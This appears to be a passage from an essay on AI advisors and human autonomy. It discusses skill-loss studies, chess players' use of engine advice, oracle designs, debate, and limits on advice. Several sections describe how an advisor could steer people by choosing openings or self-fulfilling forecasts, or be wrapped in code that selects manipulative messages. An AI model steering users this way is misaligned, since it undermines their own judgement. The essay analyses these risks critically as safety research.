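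Direct evidence of harm was rarer still. About 0.018% of conversations, some 270 in the sample, contained signs that someone had acted against their own values. A few people regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which a person's value judgements had demonstrably become distorted. Such distortion may be very rare, or it may go undetected, because the main sign of harm is regret and someone whose values had changed would have no reason to regret acting on the new ones.

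Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations the classifiers had flagged. This supports the assumption in Oberman's reliance model that a system seeking approval can gain from users' dependence. Among conversations with user feedback, flagged ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI, the users or the mix of people leaving feedback had changed. They saw only single conversations, so they couldn't track whether anyone went on to form a habit of relying on the AI.

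The evidence about lost skill is better. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a study of doctors who had started using AI to help them find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were trained specialists using a benevolent tool that did what they wanted.

AI help can also leave learners worse off. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people in total. AI help improved people's immediate results, but they then did about 0.4 standard deviations worse without it. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In a school mathematics trial that Yao describes, ordinary access to ChatGPT raised practice grades by 48% but lowered later exam grades by 17%, while a version that gave hints raised practice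 grades without that loss.

Such costs can take a long time to appear. According to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*, students' homework scores rose by 18% within six months after they started using AI, and their closed-book exam scores fell by 20%. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use AI, so part of the decline may have other causes. Like these students, the teacher would have trouble noticing a loss, because her decisions would keep turning out well. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's results with AI were likewise too high to be a good guide to how well they would do alone.

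Yao's own research suggests that skill loss isn't inevitable. It follows 10,419 users of a programming contest website from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so the study measures a pattern that AI help would tend to leave, including more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections. Ordinary users who showed the pattern more strongly improved slightly more slowly. People who had qualified for contests that ban AI showed no clear link, and in recent cohorts those who shifted further towards the pattern did better in the contests. Yao suggests that they used AI to practise more effectively, while others used it to avoid practising. People may have more reason to learn from AI help if they know they will have to perform without it.

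### What chess players do with superhuman advice

Chess players are the closest we have to a society that already lives with vastly superior advice. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and programs have become far stronger since. Anyone with a phone can now see what a much better player would do in nearly any position.

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed using chess to study advice from a superintelligence. A player would get advice from a much stronger program without knowing whether it was designed to help them win or make them lose. The researchers were mainly worried about hostile advisors, but they also observed that the strongest move can look bizarre to a human. A friendly program may therefore have to suggest moves that look strong as well, or the player will ignore it.

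Even a player who trusts a chess program completely may be unable to use its best move. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that a program's evaluation often depends on a precise sequence of follow-up moves that most people could not find. A club player who makes the recommended move may therefore lose, and would do better with a simpler one. To give good advice, the program has to predict what the player will do next.

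The same is true of the teacher's career, since retraining is good advice only if she would finish the course. An advisor that refused to predict her behaviour would often give worse advice. This counts against a simple ban on predicting people, but it doesn't justify choosing words to bring about a particular decision.

Most chess players don't use AI advice as much as they could. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) is a study of 52,000 people on the chess website Lichess over more than five years. After any game, players can get a free analysis of their mistakes from a superhuman program. They did so for 15% of games, and 71% of players never used it in their first 50 games. Those who used it improved faster, but only because they were more motivated to begin with. After adjusting for motivation, the researchers found that the advice had no effect on learning on average. Stronger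 players used it more often and benefited more from it, so the gap between strong and weak players widened.

An older kind of chess computer seems to have been more useful. Yao cites research in which training with one raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Players used those computers as opponents, so they still had to find every move themselves. Looking at the right answer after the game takes much less effort, which may explain the different results.

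Players find it hard to resist help that is available during practice. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week randomised trial by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani. The participants were 216 chess club members, about half of them aged 18 or younger, according to Glessmer's (2026) *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. Everyone got automatic tips at important moments, and one group could also press a button for help at any time.

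The group with the button improved by 30%, and the group without it by 64%. Players with the button asked for help about 5 times per game in the first week and 11 times per game in the last. They told the researchers they knew they were relying on it too much, and many found the training less rewarding as a result. The damage came from asking for help with problems that were hard but within their ability. Stronger players were no better at resisting than beginners, although highly motivated players were harmed less.

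This is probably the most worrying result for the claim that people stay free because they can refuse advice. These players wanted to improve, understood what the button was doing to them and could have stopped pressing it at any moment. But they pressed it more each week despite having good reason not to, which makes it hard to say that they were governing themselves well. A benevolent advisor could hold back when it saw this happening, though it would then be deciding how much help people should have.

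Riedl and Bogert used 42 major updates to the website as natural experiments and found that shared advice from one program narrowed the range of openings people played, an effect no single player would notice. The best players also arguably play more like computers than their predecessors did, according to *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022). Each player is free to play any opening, but together they have become more alike. If millions of people asked one advisor about their careers, the range of careers they chose might narrow too.

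The comparison with chess is limited because the goal of the game is fixed, so a program can recommend a move without any judgment about whether the player should care about winning. Chess players also may not consult a computer during a serious contest, and most of life has no such rule. They therefore have a strong reason to keep their own skill, and they regularly find out how much of it they have. The teacher has no such contest in which to find out how well she could manage her life without the advisor.

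### Testing whether people endorse the change

This evidence doesn't show how much further a superintelligence could move people than today's systems do. If today's advantage comes from saying more, it may level off once people can't read any faster. But a superintelligence could be more persuasive without saying more if it could find the few facts that matter most to a particular listener.

Benevolence could also change the results in either direction. An advisor that wasn't trying to win an argument might influence people less than a system assigned a side to argue. But people who want help may be much easier to influence than paid volunteers who have never thought about the question.

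None of the persuasion trials can show whether people who changed their minds would approve of how they were persuaded. A 13-point shift on a policy question could come from learning something important or from exhaustion after 37 claims. Asking people whether they are happy with their new opinion isn't enough, because the conversation may have changed what they are happy with.

A better study would use a real decision that depends on people's values but does little harm if it goes badly. For example, the researchers could pay for an evening course and let each participant choose between one that improves their job security and one that teaches a craft. The study could run as follows:

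1. Before getting any advice, participants write down which course they lean towards and which kinds of influence they would object to.
2. The researchers randomly give them one of two honest conversations with an AI. Both contain the same facts, but one opens with security and the other with the craft. A third group gets no advice.
3. Everyone chooses a course.
4. Before the courses start, participants read a conversation of the other kind and learn how the choices differed between the groups. They then choose again from scratch, because people who only have the option to switch tend to keep what they have.
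5. A year later, the researchers ask whether they stand by the choice and the way they reached it, and compare the answers with what they wrote at the start.

Suppose 1,000 people have each conversation, and 60% choose the craft after hearing about it first but only 40% after hearing about security first. What they heard first then determined the choice of at least one person in five, give or take about four percentage points. If the gap nearly disappears when people find out about this influence and choose again, there is a good case that the first choice wasn't really theirs. People who wrote at the start that they would object to this kind of influence, but no longer mind it a year later, would need particular attention because the conversation may have changed their standards as well as their choice.

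The gap might also stay at 20 points, with both groups content a year later and nobody objecting to what caused it. People whose choice depended on the opening would then be in the teacher's position, and asking about endorsement could not distinguish good advice from steering. The study would at least measure how many such people there are, which the trials so far have not done.

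## Proposals to weaken the advice or make it transparent

An advisor would influence people less if it said less, if others could contest what it said, or if people made up their minds before hearing it. Researchers have designed systems of all three kinds, though mostly to contain hostile AI or to improve decisions such as medical diagnoses. The schoolteacher could also use most of these methods, with varying success.

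### Short answers, and answers scored unread

The simplest restriction is a list of permitted answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls such a system a low-bandwidth oracle. Suppose the advisor may tell the teacher only "leave", "stay" or "wait a year". It can no longer choose an opening, an order or a tone. The restriction reduces its options from 1,140 true briefings of three facts each to three possible messages.

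Three messages are still enough to produce every outcome she was considering. If she defers to the advisor, one word decides her career, and she gets no reasons to check. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking questions where naming an answer makes it much more likely to come true, because the oracle then largely determines the outcome. "Will I finish the course?" is such a question. "Do local firms take on trainees over forty?" is safer, because hearing the answer doesn't change it.

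The restriction also weakens as the user asks more questions, because ten yes-or-no answers can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, almost as many as there are briefings. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want an oracle whose only goal is its score on the present question, and they want users to finish scoring each answer before asking another question. A benevolent advisor doesn't fit that design, because it cares how the teacher's whole life goes.

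Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give long answers. It removes the motive to choose an answer for its effect on the listener. One round might go like this:

1. The teacher asks how likely she is to finish the electrician's course.
2. The oracle writes down a probability, which nobody reads yet.
3. A random draw decides what happens to the answer. Say there is a 1% chance of erasure.
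4. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down. Only then does she read it.
5. If the draw erases the answer, she never sees it. An automatic system waits to see whether she finishes and scores the oracle on its accuracy.

The oracle can earn a score only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads it. Suppose her chance of finishing without a forecast is 60%, and the penalty is the squared error. If the oracle answers *o*, its expected penalty in an erased round is

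0.6(1 − *o*)² + 0.4*o*².

This comes to 0.24 for an answer of 60%, 0.33 for 90% and 0.40 for 20%. An answer of 60% gives the lowest possible value.

An oracle scored on answers she did read would instead gain by making her predictable, whether or not that was good for her. In the earlier example, hearing 90% gave her a 90% chance and hearing 20% gave her a 20% chance. The expected penalties for those forecasts are 0.09 and 0.16, so this oracle would encourage her. But if the discouraging forecast had been 5% and equally self-fulfilling, its expected penalty would be under 0.05, and the oracle would discourage her. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the counterfactual design removes this incentive to make people predictable because what happens in the world where they read the answer has no effect on the score.

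Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's forecast became public, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would earn if nobody read its forecasts, but its public forecasts stayed wrong. For the company that would have earned 6, the only accurate public forecast would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A forecaster rewarded for accurate public forecasts would therefore have had a reason to publish 10.5, which is 75% more than the company would have earned without a public forecast.

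The design removes the AI's motive to influence people, but its answers still influence them. The teacher still hears 60%, which in the earlier example raised her chance to 75%. This influence matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that help them keep the predicted harm from happening. If the teacher asks how likely she is to burn out by June, she needs to know the chance if nobody warns her.

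This design has considerable drawbacks. The oracle can answer only questions that an automatic system can later score, which rules out "Should I leave?" In the erased rounds, the person asking gets no answer. At a 1% erasure rate, that would happen to 10,000 of every million people asking about a worrying symptom. They couldn't ask a second oracle the same question either, because the first would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The forum post *Contest* adds that people would have to give up free-ranging questions and long discussions to clarify terms. It may also be hard to build an oracle that ignores its own effects. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, one that ignores them completely is unlikely to arise by default, and the versions people have some idea how to build are less safe than certain versions nobody knows how to build.

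### Advisors that don't model the listener

An advisor without a model of the teacher would give her the same answer it would give anyone else who asked the same question, much like a reference book. It could not work out which opening would make her in particular resign.

Withholding information about the listener from today's AI advisors would do little to reduce their influence. In trials by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, giving a persuasive AI this information added less than half a point to its effect. Withholding it might reduce a superintelligence's influence much more, but the advisor could still steer a population. If one standard answer leads more teachers to quit than another, whoever picks the answer decides some of their careers without knowing anything about them. The advice would also be worse, just as a chess program gives worse advice when it ignores who has to play its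 moves.

Bengio's Scientist AI, the disinterested predictor, could still predict people. Its developers would train it on a fixed set of data, and as *AI Safety* (2026) explains, it would gain nothing in training by causing the changes it forecasts. The training data would also separate facts from claims. For example, it would record "Retraining after forty is a mistake" as something a particular person wrote on a particular date, so the predictor would learn to explain the opinion without adopting it.

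Self-fulfilling forecasts remain a difficulty, because 20% and 90% can each be an accurate answer to the teacher's question once she hears it. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to ordinary program code outside the predictor, which would apply explicit criteria that people can audit. If no forecast would be accurate once published, the code could pick the least inaccurate one. Somebody still chooses which forecast the teacher hears, but does so by writing a rule that she can read and her representatives can change, which a republican should count as a gain.

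The main drawback is that such a system gives probabilities and no recommendations. It can estimate how satisfied the teacher would be in either career, but Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that it is not guaranteed to converge on moral truth. They also accept that someone could build the disinterested predictor into a system that does have goals, so the resulting advisor might not be disinterested. A short program could use the predictor to estimate what the teacher would do after each possible opening message, then send the one predicted to lead to the preferred result. This would bring back the steering, though an inspector could at least read the program's code.

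The evidence so far is mostly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain assumptions hold, but they specify only what the data-labelling step must achieve, not a finished method for it. LawZero (2026), the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These will initially block harmful actions by other AI systems, so evidence about how people respond to advice from a disinterested predictor may take longer.

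### Debates, panels and stated aims

The proposals above limit what an advisor can say or want, whereas debate adds a second advisor. One argues that the teacher should leave her job, the other that she should stay, and she judges between them. If the first dwells on her Sunday evenings and leaves out the pension, the second has a strong incentive to mention it. Debate therefore prevents an advisor from steering her by omission, at least when the opponent notices what was left out and she can follow its explanation.

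Early results were promising for questions of fact. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then used weaker AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat a single advisor that had to argue for a randomly assigned answer, but its advantage over letting the judge answer alone depended on the task. It helped most clearly when the debaters had read something that the judge hadn't. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed claims about Covid-19, on which people already had strong views. Human judges were about 10% more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single AI advisor.

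These experiments compare debate with an advisor that often argues for something false. The advisor in the scenario is honest, so debate has less to correct, though it could still show the teacher true facts that a single briefing left out. But the questions in all these studies had a right answer, and judges were scored on whether they found it. When the teacher asks whether security should matter more to her than a craft, the better debater may win on skill alone. If one superintelligence argues both sides, it also knows how she will judge each version of the debate, so it can determine the result by choosing which version to show her.

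Independent advisors would make that harder, though the number of advisors also affects how accurately people answer. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people in Japan to predict strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend or whether speed daters wanted to meet again. People made a first guess, saw advice from one, three or five AI models, then answered again. Each model was right 70% of the time. In the income task, people with three advisors got 73.7% right, compared with 70.6% for those with one. Three advisors also beat one in the dating task, but there was no detectable difference in the reoffending task. Increasing the number from three to five brought no further gain.

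Agreement among the advisors put people under pressure. In the income task, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, but 60% of the time when one of the three agreed with them. A single dissenter among five advisors also made people less likely to switch in two of the three tasks. With a three-to-two split, the advice no longer improved accuracy. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could manufacture an "artificial majority", since AI advisors are easy to copy.

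Three honest superintelligences would presumably agree about almost every fact, and people find it hardest to resist a unanimous panel. This is harmless when the question is what electricians earn, but more worrying when the advisors share a view about how the person they advise should live, perhaps because the same few companies built them. A designer could add a dissenter to reduce the pressure, but if it always objected, its objections would soon carry no information, and if it objected only when the designer wanted people to hesitate, the designer would still be steering them.

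An advisor could also state its aims and reasons openly. Anthropic's rule about influence one would be comfortable disclosing encourages this. Stating the aims helps because people are bad at detecting them on their own. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an AI assistant that favored one side. Their posts and later opinions shifted toward that side. Only 10% noticed the slant when it matched their own view, and 30% when it didn't.

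The evidence for stating reasons is weaker. Buijsman and colleagues conclude that current techniques for explaining an AI's output do not make users more likely to accept right answers or reject wrong ones. The South Korean pension experiment likewise found that a short explanation made no detectable difference. Much of that research concerns systems whose workings nobody understands well, so a superintelligence that could accurately explain itself might do better. But it would still choose the wording of its explanation, and the effect on the teacher would be predictable.

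### Deciding before the advice arrives

The wording of advice can't affect a judgement that somebody has already made. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a method that relies on this. A person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without hearing from the AI, and that person's answer is final. When there are only two options, at least one person has always reached the final answer without the AI's advice.

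Berger and colleagues recombined more than 41,000 recorded judgements from ten datasets, covering skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfakes, online reviews and other subjects. The method was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with advice that came with an explanation. The difference arose when the first person and the AI disagreed:

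| | Right after hearing the AI's advice | Right after a second person decided |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who heard the advice mostly stuck to their first answer. This helped them when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right 77% of the time, so independent judgement did better overall. The method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

With a superintelligent AI, accuracy becomes an argument against the method. Suppose the AI is practically never wrong and each person is right 70% of the time, independently of the other. The method then fails whenever both people are wrong, which happens in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. Someone who copied the AI would make almost no mistakes. In diagnosis, nine avoidable errors per hundred cases are far too many to accept for the sake of independence.

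The second person is a problem in the teacher's career decision, because a stranger who breaks the tie between her and the advisor has more say over her life than the advisor did. She could keep the useful part of the proposal without a second person by writing down her own decision and reasons before she asks for advice, then comparing them with the advice. The advice may still change her mind, but she will have a record of what she thought without it.

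Another approach lets a program decide when to stay silent. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, start from the fact that help can make decisions worse. They train a model on the decisions of people who did and didn't see an AI's suggestion, and estimate for each case

value of showing it = expected error without it − expected error with it.

The program shows the suggestion only if this value is positive and high enough to stay within a limit on how often it may show suggestions. In a test on spotting fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time without help, 76% when they always saw the AI's suggestion, and about 81% when the program chose which suggestions to show. On noisy images, the suggestions helped on average, and the best selection did only slightly better than showing all of them.

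Two further studies, with 545 people, compared letting the program decide when to help with letting people ask for help. The program's approach did better on images, 80% to 77%, with no detectable difference on emails. People followed 96% of the email suggestions they requested and 85% of those the program supplied unasked.

This method can protect people from distracting or misleading advice, but it still steers them, because the program withholds information based on how it predicts that information will affect what they do. That seems acceptable for emails, since everyone wants to avoid fraud and somebody can check which emails were fraudulent. To apply the formula to the teacher, a designer would have to define what counts as an error in choosing a career, and that definition would already favour security or a craft.

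In Socratic questioning, the advisor asks her what she would miss, what she has enjoyed making and how a bad year would affect her, but leaves the conclusion to her. The school mathematics trial offers some indirect support, since students who got hints from an AI avoided the loss that came with ordinary access. But questions can also steer her. In the original example, the advisor could get her to put off the decision for a year by asking her to describe a good day at work. She could reduce this influence by choosing the topics herself, or by having the advisor work through a standard list she had read beforehand. Questioning is also slow, which makes it a poor fit for urgent problems such as chest pains.

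Buijsman and colleagues would choose safeguards according to the kind of decision. They distinguish autonomy in a particular domain from autonomy in life as a whole, and accept that giving up some skills, such as mental arithmetic, is usually harmless. When a person needs to keep a skill, they suggest giving the AI a separate task. In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and an AI examined the same scans independently, and the hospital followed up if either saw a possible cancer. Screening improved, and the radiologist went on reading scans unaided. If a person and an AI must work on the same task, regular practice without the AI could maintain the person's skills, as it does for pilots. Buijsman and colleagues knew of no results on whether practice designed for AI users works.

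They also want systems to warn people when the advice may be unreliable. One American program estimates whether patients asking for opioids are addicted, and it can count painkillers that they bought for their pets. A warning that some prescriptions came from a vet would give the doctor a reason to overrule the program's estimate. A superintelligence would rarely make that mistake, so the useful warning for the teacher might be about her values. The advisor could tell her "you have ranked security and craft differently each time I asked", and say nothing more.

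To protect people's values, Buijsman and colleagues propose deliberate friction (pauses or extra steps that make people reflect) and systems that adapt to each user's values so that users don't drift towards the system's. If the teacher had to wait overnight before acting on any advice about resigning, she would lose little and could reconsider a decision made on a bad evening. Buijsman and colleagues admit that friction needs more testing. A system can adapt only to the values she has settled, and to do so it needs the detailed model of her that some of the other proposals would take away.

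### Helping without guiding anyone

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay "Free to Optimize" suggests how a powerful, benevolent system could help people without managing their individual lives. He starts from the legal principle that courts should follow precedent. A judge could sometimes reach a better result by ignoring precedent, but people can plan their lives around the law only if they can predict it. A superintelligence might similarly improve the background conditions under which everyone lives and leave individuals to decide how to live within them.

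An advice-only system would have to improve people's options by advising whoever sets the conditions under which they choose. It might tell the government how to let teachers keep their pensions when they change jobs, and tell colleges how to run evening courses cheaply, but say nothing to a teacher about her own career. She would have better options without being persuaded to take any of them.

If the AI advised only legislators, it could still predict that portable pensions would lead some teachers to resign, and perhaps which ones, but it would have far less control over individuals. An AI that can choose between two ways of opening a conversation with each of 1,000 teachers can influence each teacher separately, which gives it 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. If it can only choose between two pension laws, it has two options, and it can't influence one teacher without also influencing hundreds of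 others, some of them in unwanted directions. The drawback is that a teacher may make a mistake that one sentence of advice would have prevented. The proposal also doesn't protect the freedom of the legislators, who now get all the advice.

Theology has a similar but much older idea. Immanuel Kant thought that if God and eternity stood constantly before people's eyes, they would obey the moral law from fear and hope, and behave like puppets. The philosopher of religion John Hick developed a broader version in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966). He argued that people created in the direct presence of an infinitely powerful, wise and loving being could not have been independent of it. In his view, God therefore put them at an "epistemic distance", in a world that can be understood as if there were no God, so that they could come to know him freely. While Luck used God to test whether domination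 is bad, Hick's argument concerns whether even a perfectly good being has to hold back for people to be independent of it.

The argument has well-known weaknesses. People often know what would be best for them and do something else, so certainty about a good being's existence may leave plenty of room for choice. In Christian tradition, Satan knew God directly and rebelled anyway. The philosopher J. L. Schellenberg has argued that a loving God would make a relationship possible for everyone open to one, and that such a relationship requires believing that God exists.

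Only part of the argument applies to the advisor. The advisor can't reward or punish anyone, so Kant's fear and hope hardly arise. Hick was also concerned with whether people could freely enter a relationship with God, and nobody needs to love the advisor freely. But the effect of constant presence does carry over. A teacher who knows that a nearly infallible answer is available at any moment may stop forming her own views, even if she never asks for it. The chess players with a help button showed how hard it is to resist asking for such an answer.

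But distance can conflict with transparency. If the advisor hid its existence, or how much it understood, people could not see how it was affecting them or object to it. It would be doing roughly what Asimov's machines did. An advisor could avoid this by being open about its abilities and its rules while staying out of most conversations. For example, everybody would know that it could tell them which career would suit them, but that it would do so only if they went to some trouble to ask.

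### Who decides how much to withhold

All these proposals face the same objection. Somebody has to write the list of permitted answers, set the rate of erasure, define an error or decide which questions the advisor leaves alone, and that choice changes what people do. If the advisor makes the choice knowing its results, it steers people as effectively by withholding advice as it did by giving it. If a company or a legislature makes the choice, it takes over part of the advisor's influence.

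Withholding advice can also kill people. Suppose a man planning a holiday complains of thirst and tiredness to an advisor that answers only the question asked. The advisor recognises untreated diabetes and says nothing. The more such an advisor knows, the more often its silence will seriously harm someone, so defenders of restricted advice can't dismiss this case as a rare accident.

The claim that limits on the advice also steer people is overstated in one respect. Steering someone requires predicting how they will respond, and a legislature that bans unrequested verdicts about people's careers doesn't know whether a particular teacher will stay or leave as a result. The ban influences her decision, as laws always have, but the legislature doesn't make it for her. A limit is least like steering when lawmakers don't know how it will turn out for particular people, so they must also avoid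 asking the advisor, which could tell them.

The natural reply to the rest of the objection is that people could set the limits for themselves, before the advisor has had a chance to influence them. The drinker who gives a friend the key to his cabinet stays in charge because the friend acts on his instructions. The teacher might likewise write three instructions before her first conversation:

- Answer factual questions in full.
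- Give no verdict about my work or family unless I ask twice, a week apart.
- Tell me at once if you think my life is in danger.

This deals well with the questions she foresaw. She learns when the evening course starts, and nobody tells her to take it. If she later regrets staying in teaching, she accepted that risk in return for deciding alone. The third instruction would also cover something like the man's diabetes if "in danger" were a little clearer. The advisor might see a 2% chance of a serious illness, and telling her could save her life or spoil a year of it. She could name a threshold, but she would be guessing, because only the advisor understands the consequences of each number. People could choose better thresholds without consulting the advisor if health services compared groups who had chosen different ones and published the results.

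It is harder to decide how she should be able to change the instructions. After three years of conversations, she may want to drop the week's delay. If she can do so at any time, the limit depends on the wishes of someone the advisor has already influenced. If she can't, she is bound by a decision she made when she knew less. A month's wait before any change, with no advice on the subject during that time, seems a reasonable compromise. It would protect her from a change of mind that lasts two weeks, but not from a gradual change in her values.

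Many people would write no instructions and keep the default, so whoever wrote the default would set the limits for them. Some of these people would have no more settled views about influence than the teacher has about security and a craft. A public vote on the default before the advisor came into use would at least give them a say in it. Children born after the vote would have no say, and would grow up with the advisor under limits that other people had chosen.

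The reply answers the complaint about steering fairly well for adults who know how they want to be influenced, but it doesn't reduce the number of deaths. If 1,000 people ask the AI to stay silent about their health and five of them die of something treatable, the death toll is the same as if a company had imposed the silence, though these five had accepted the risk for themselves. That acceptance matters a great deal for a competent adult, but it doesn't justify keeping silent about her seven-year-old's health, so warnings about children's health should probably get through whatever the parents have chosen.
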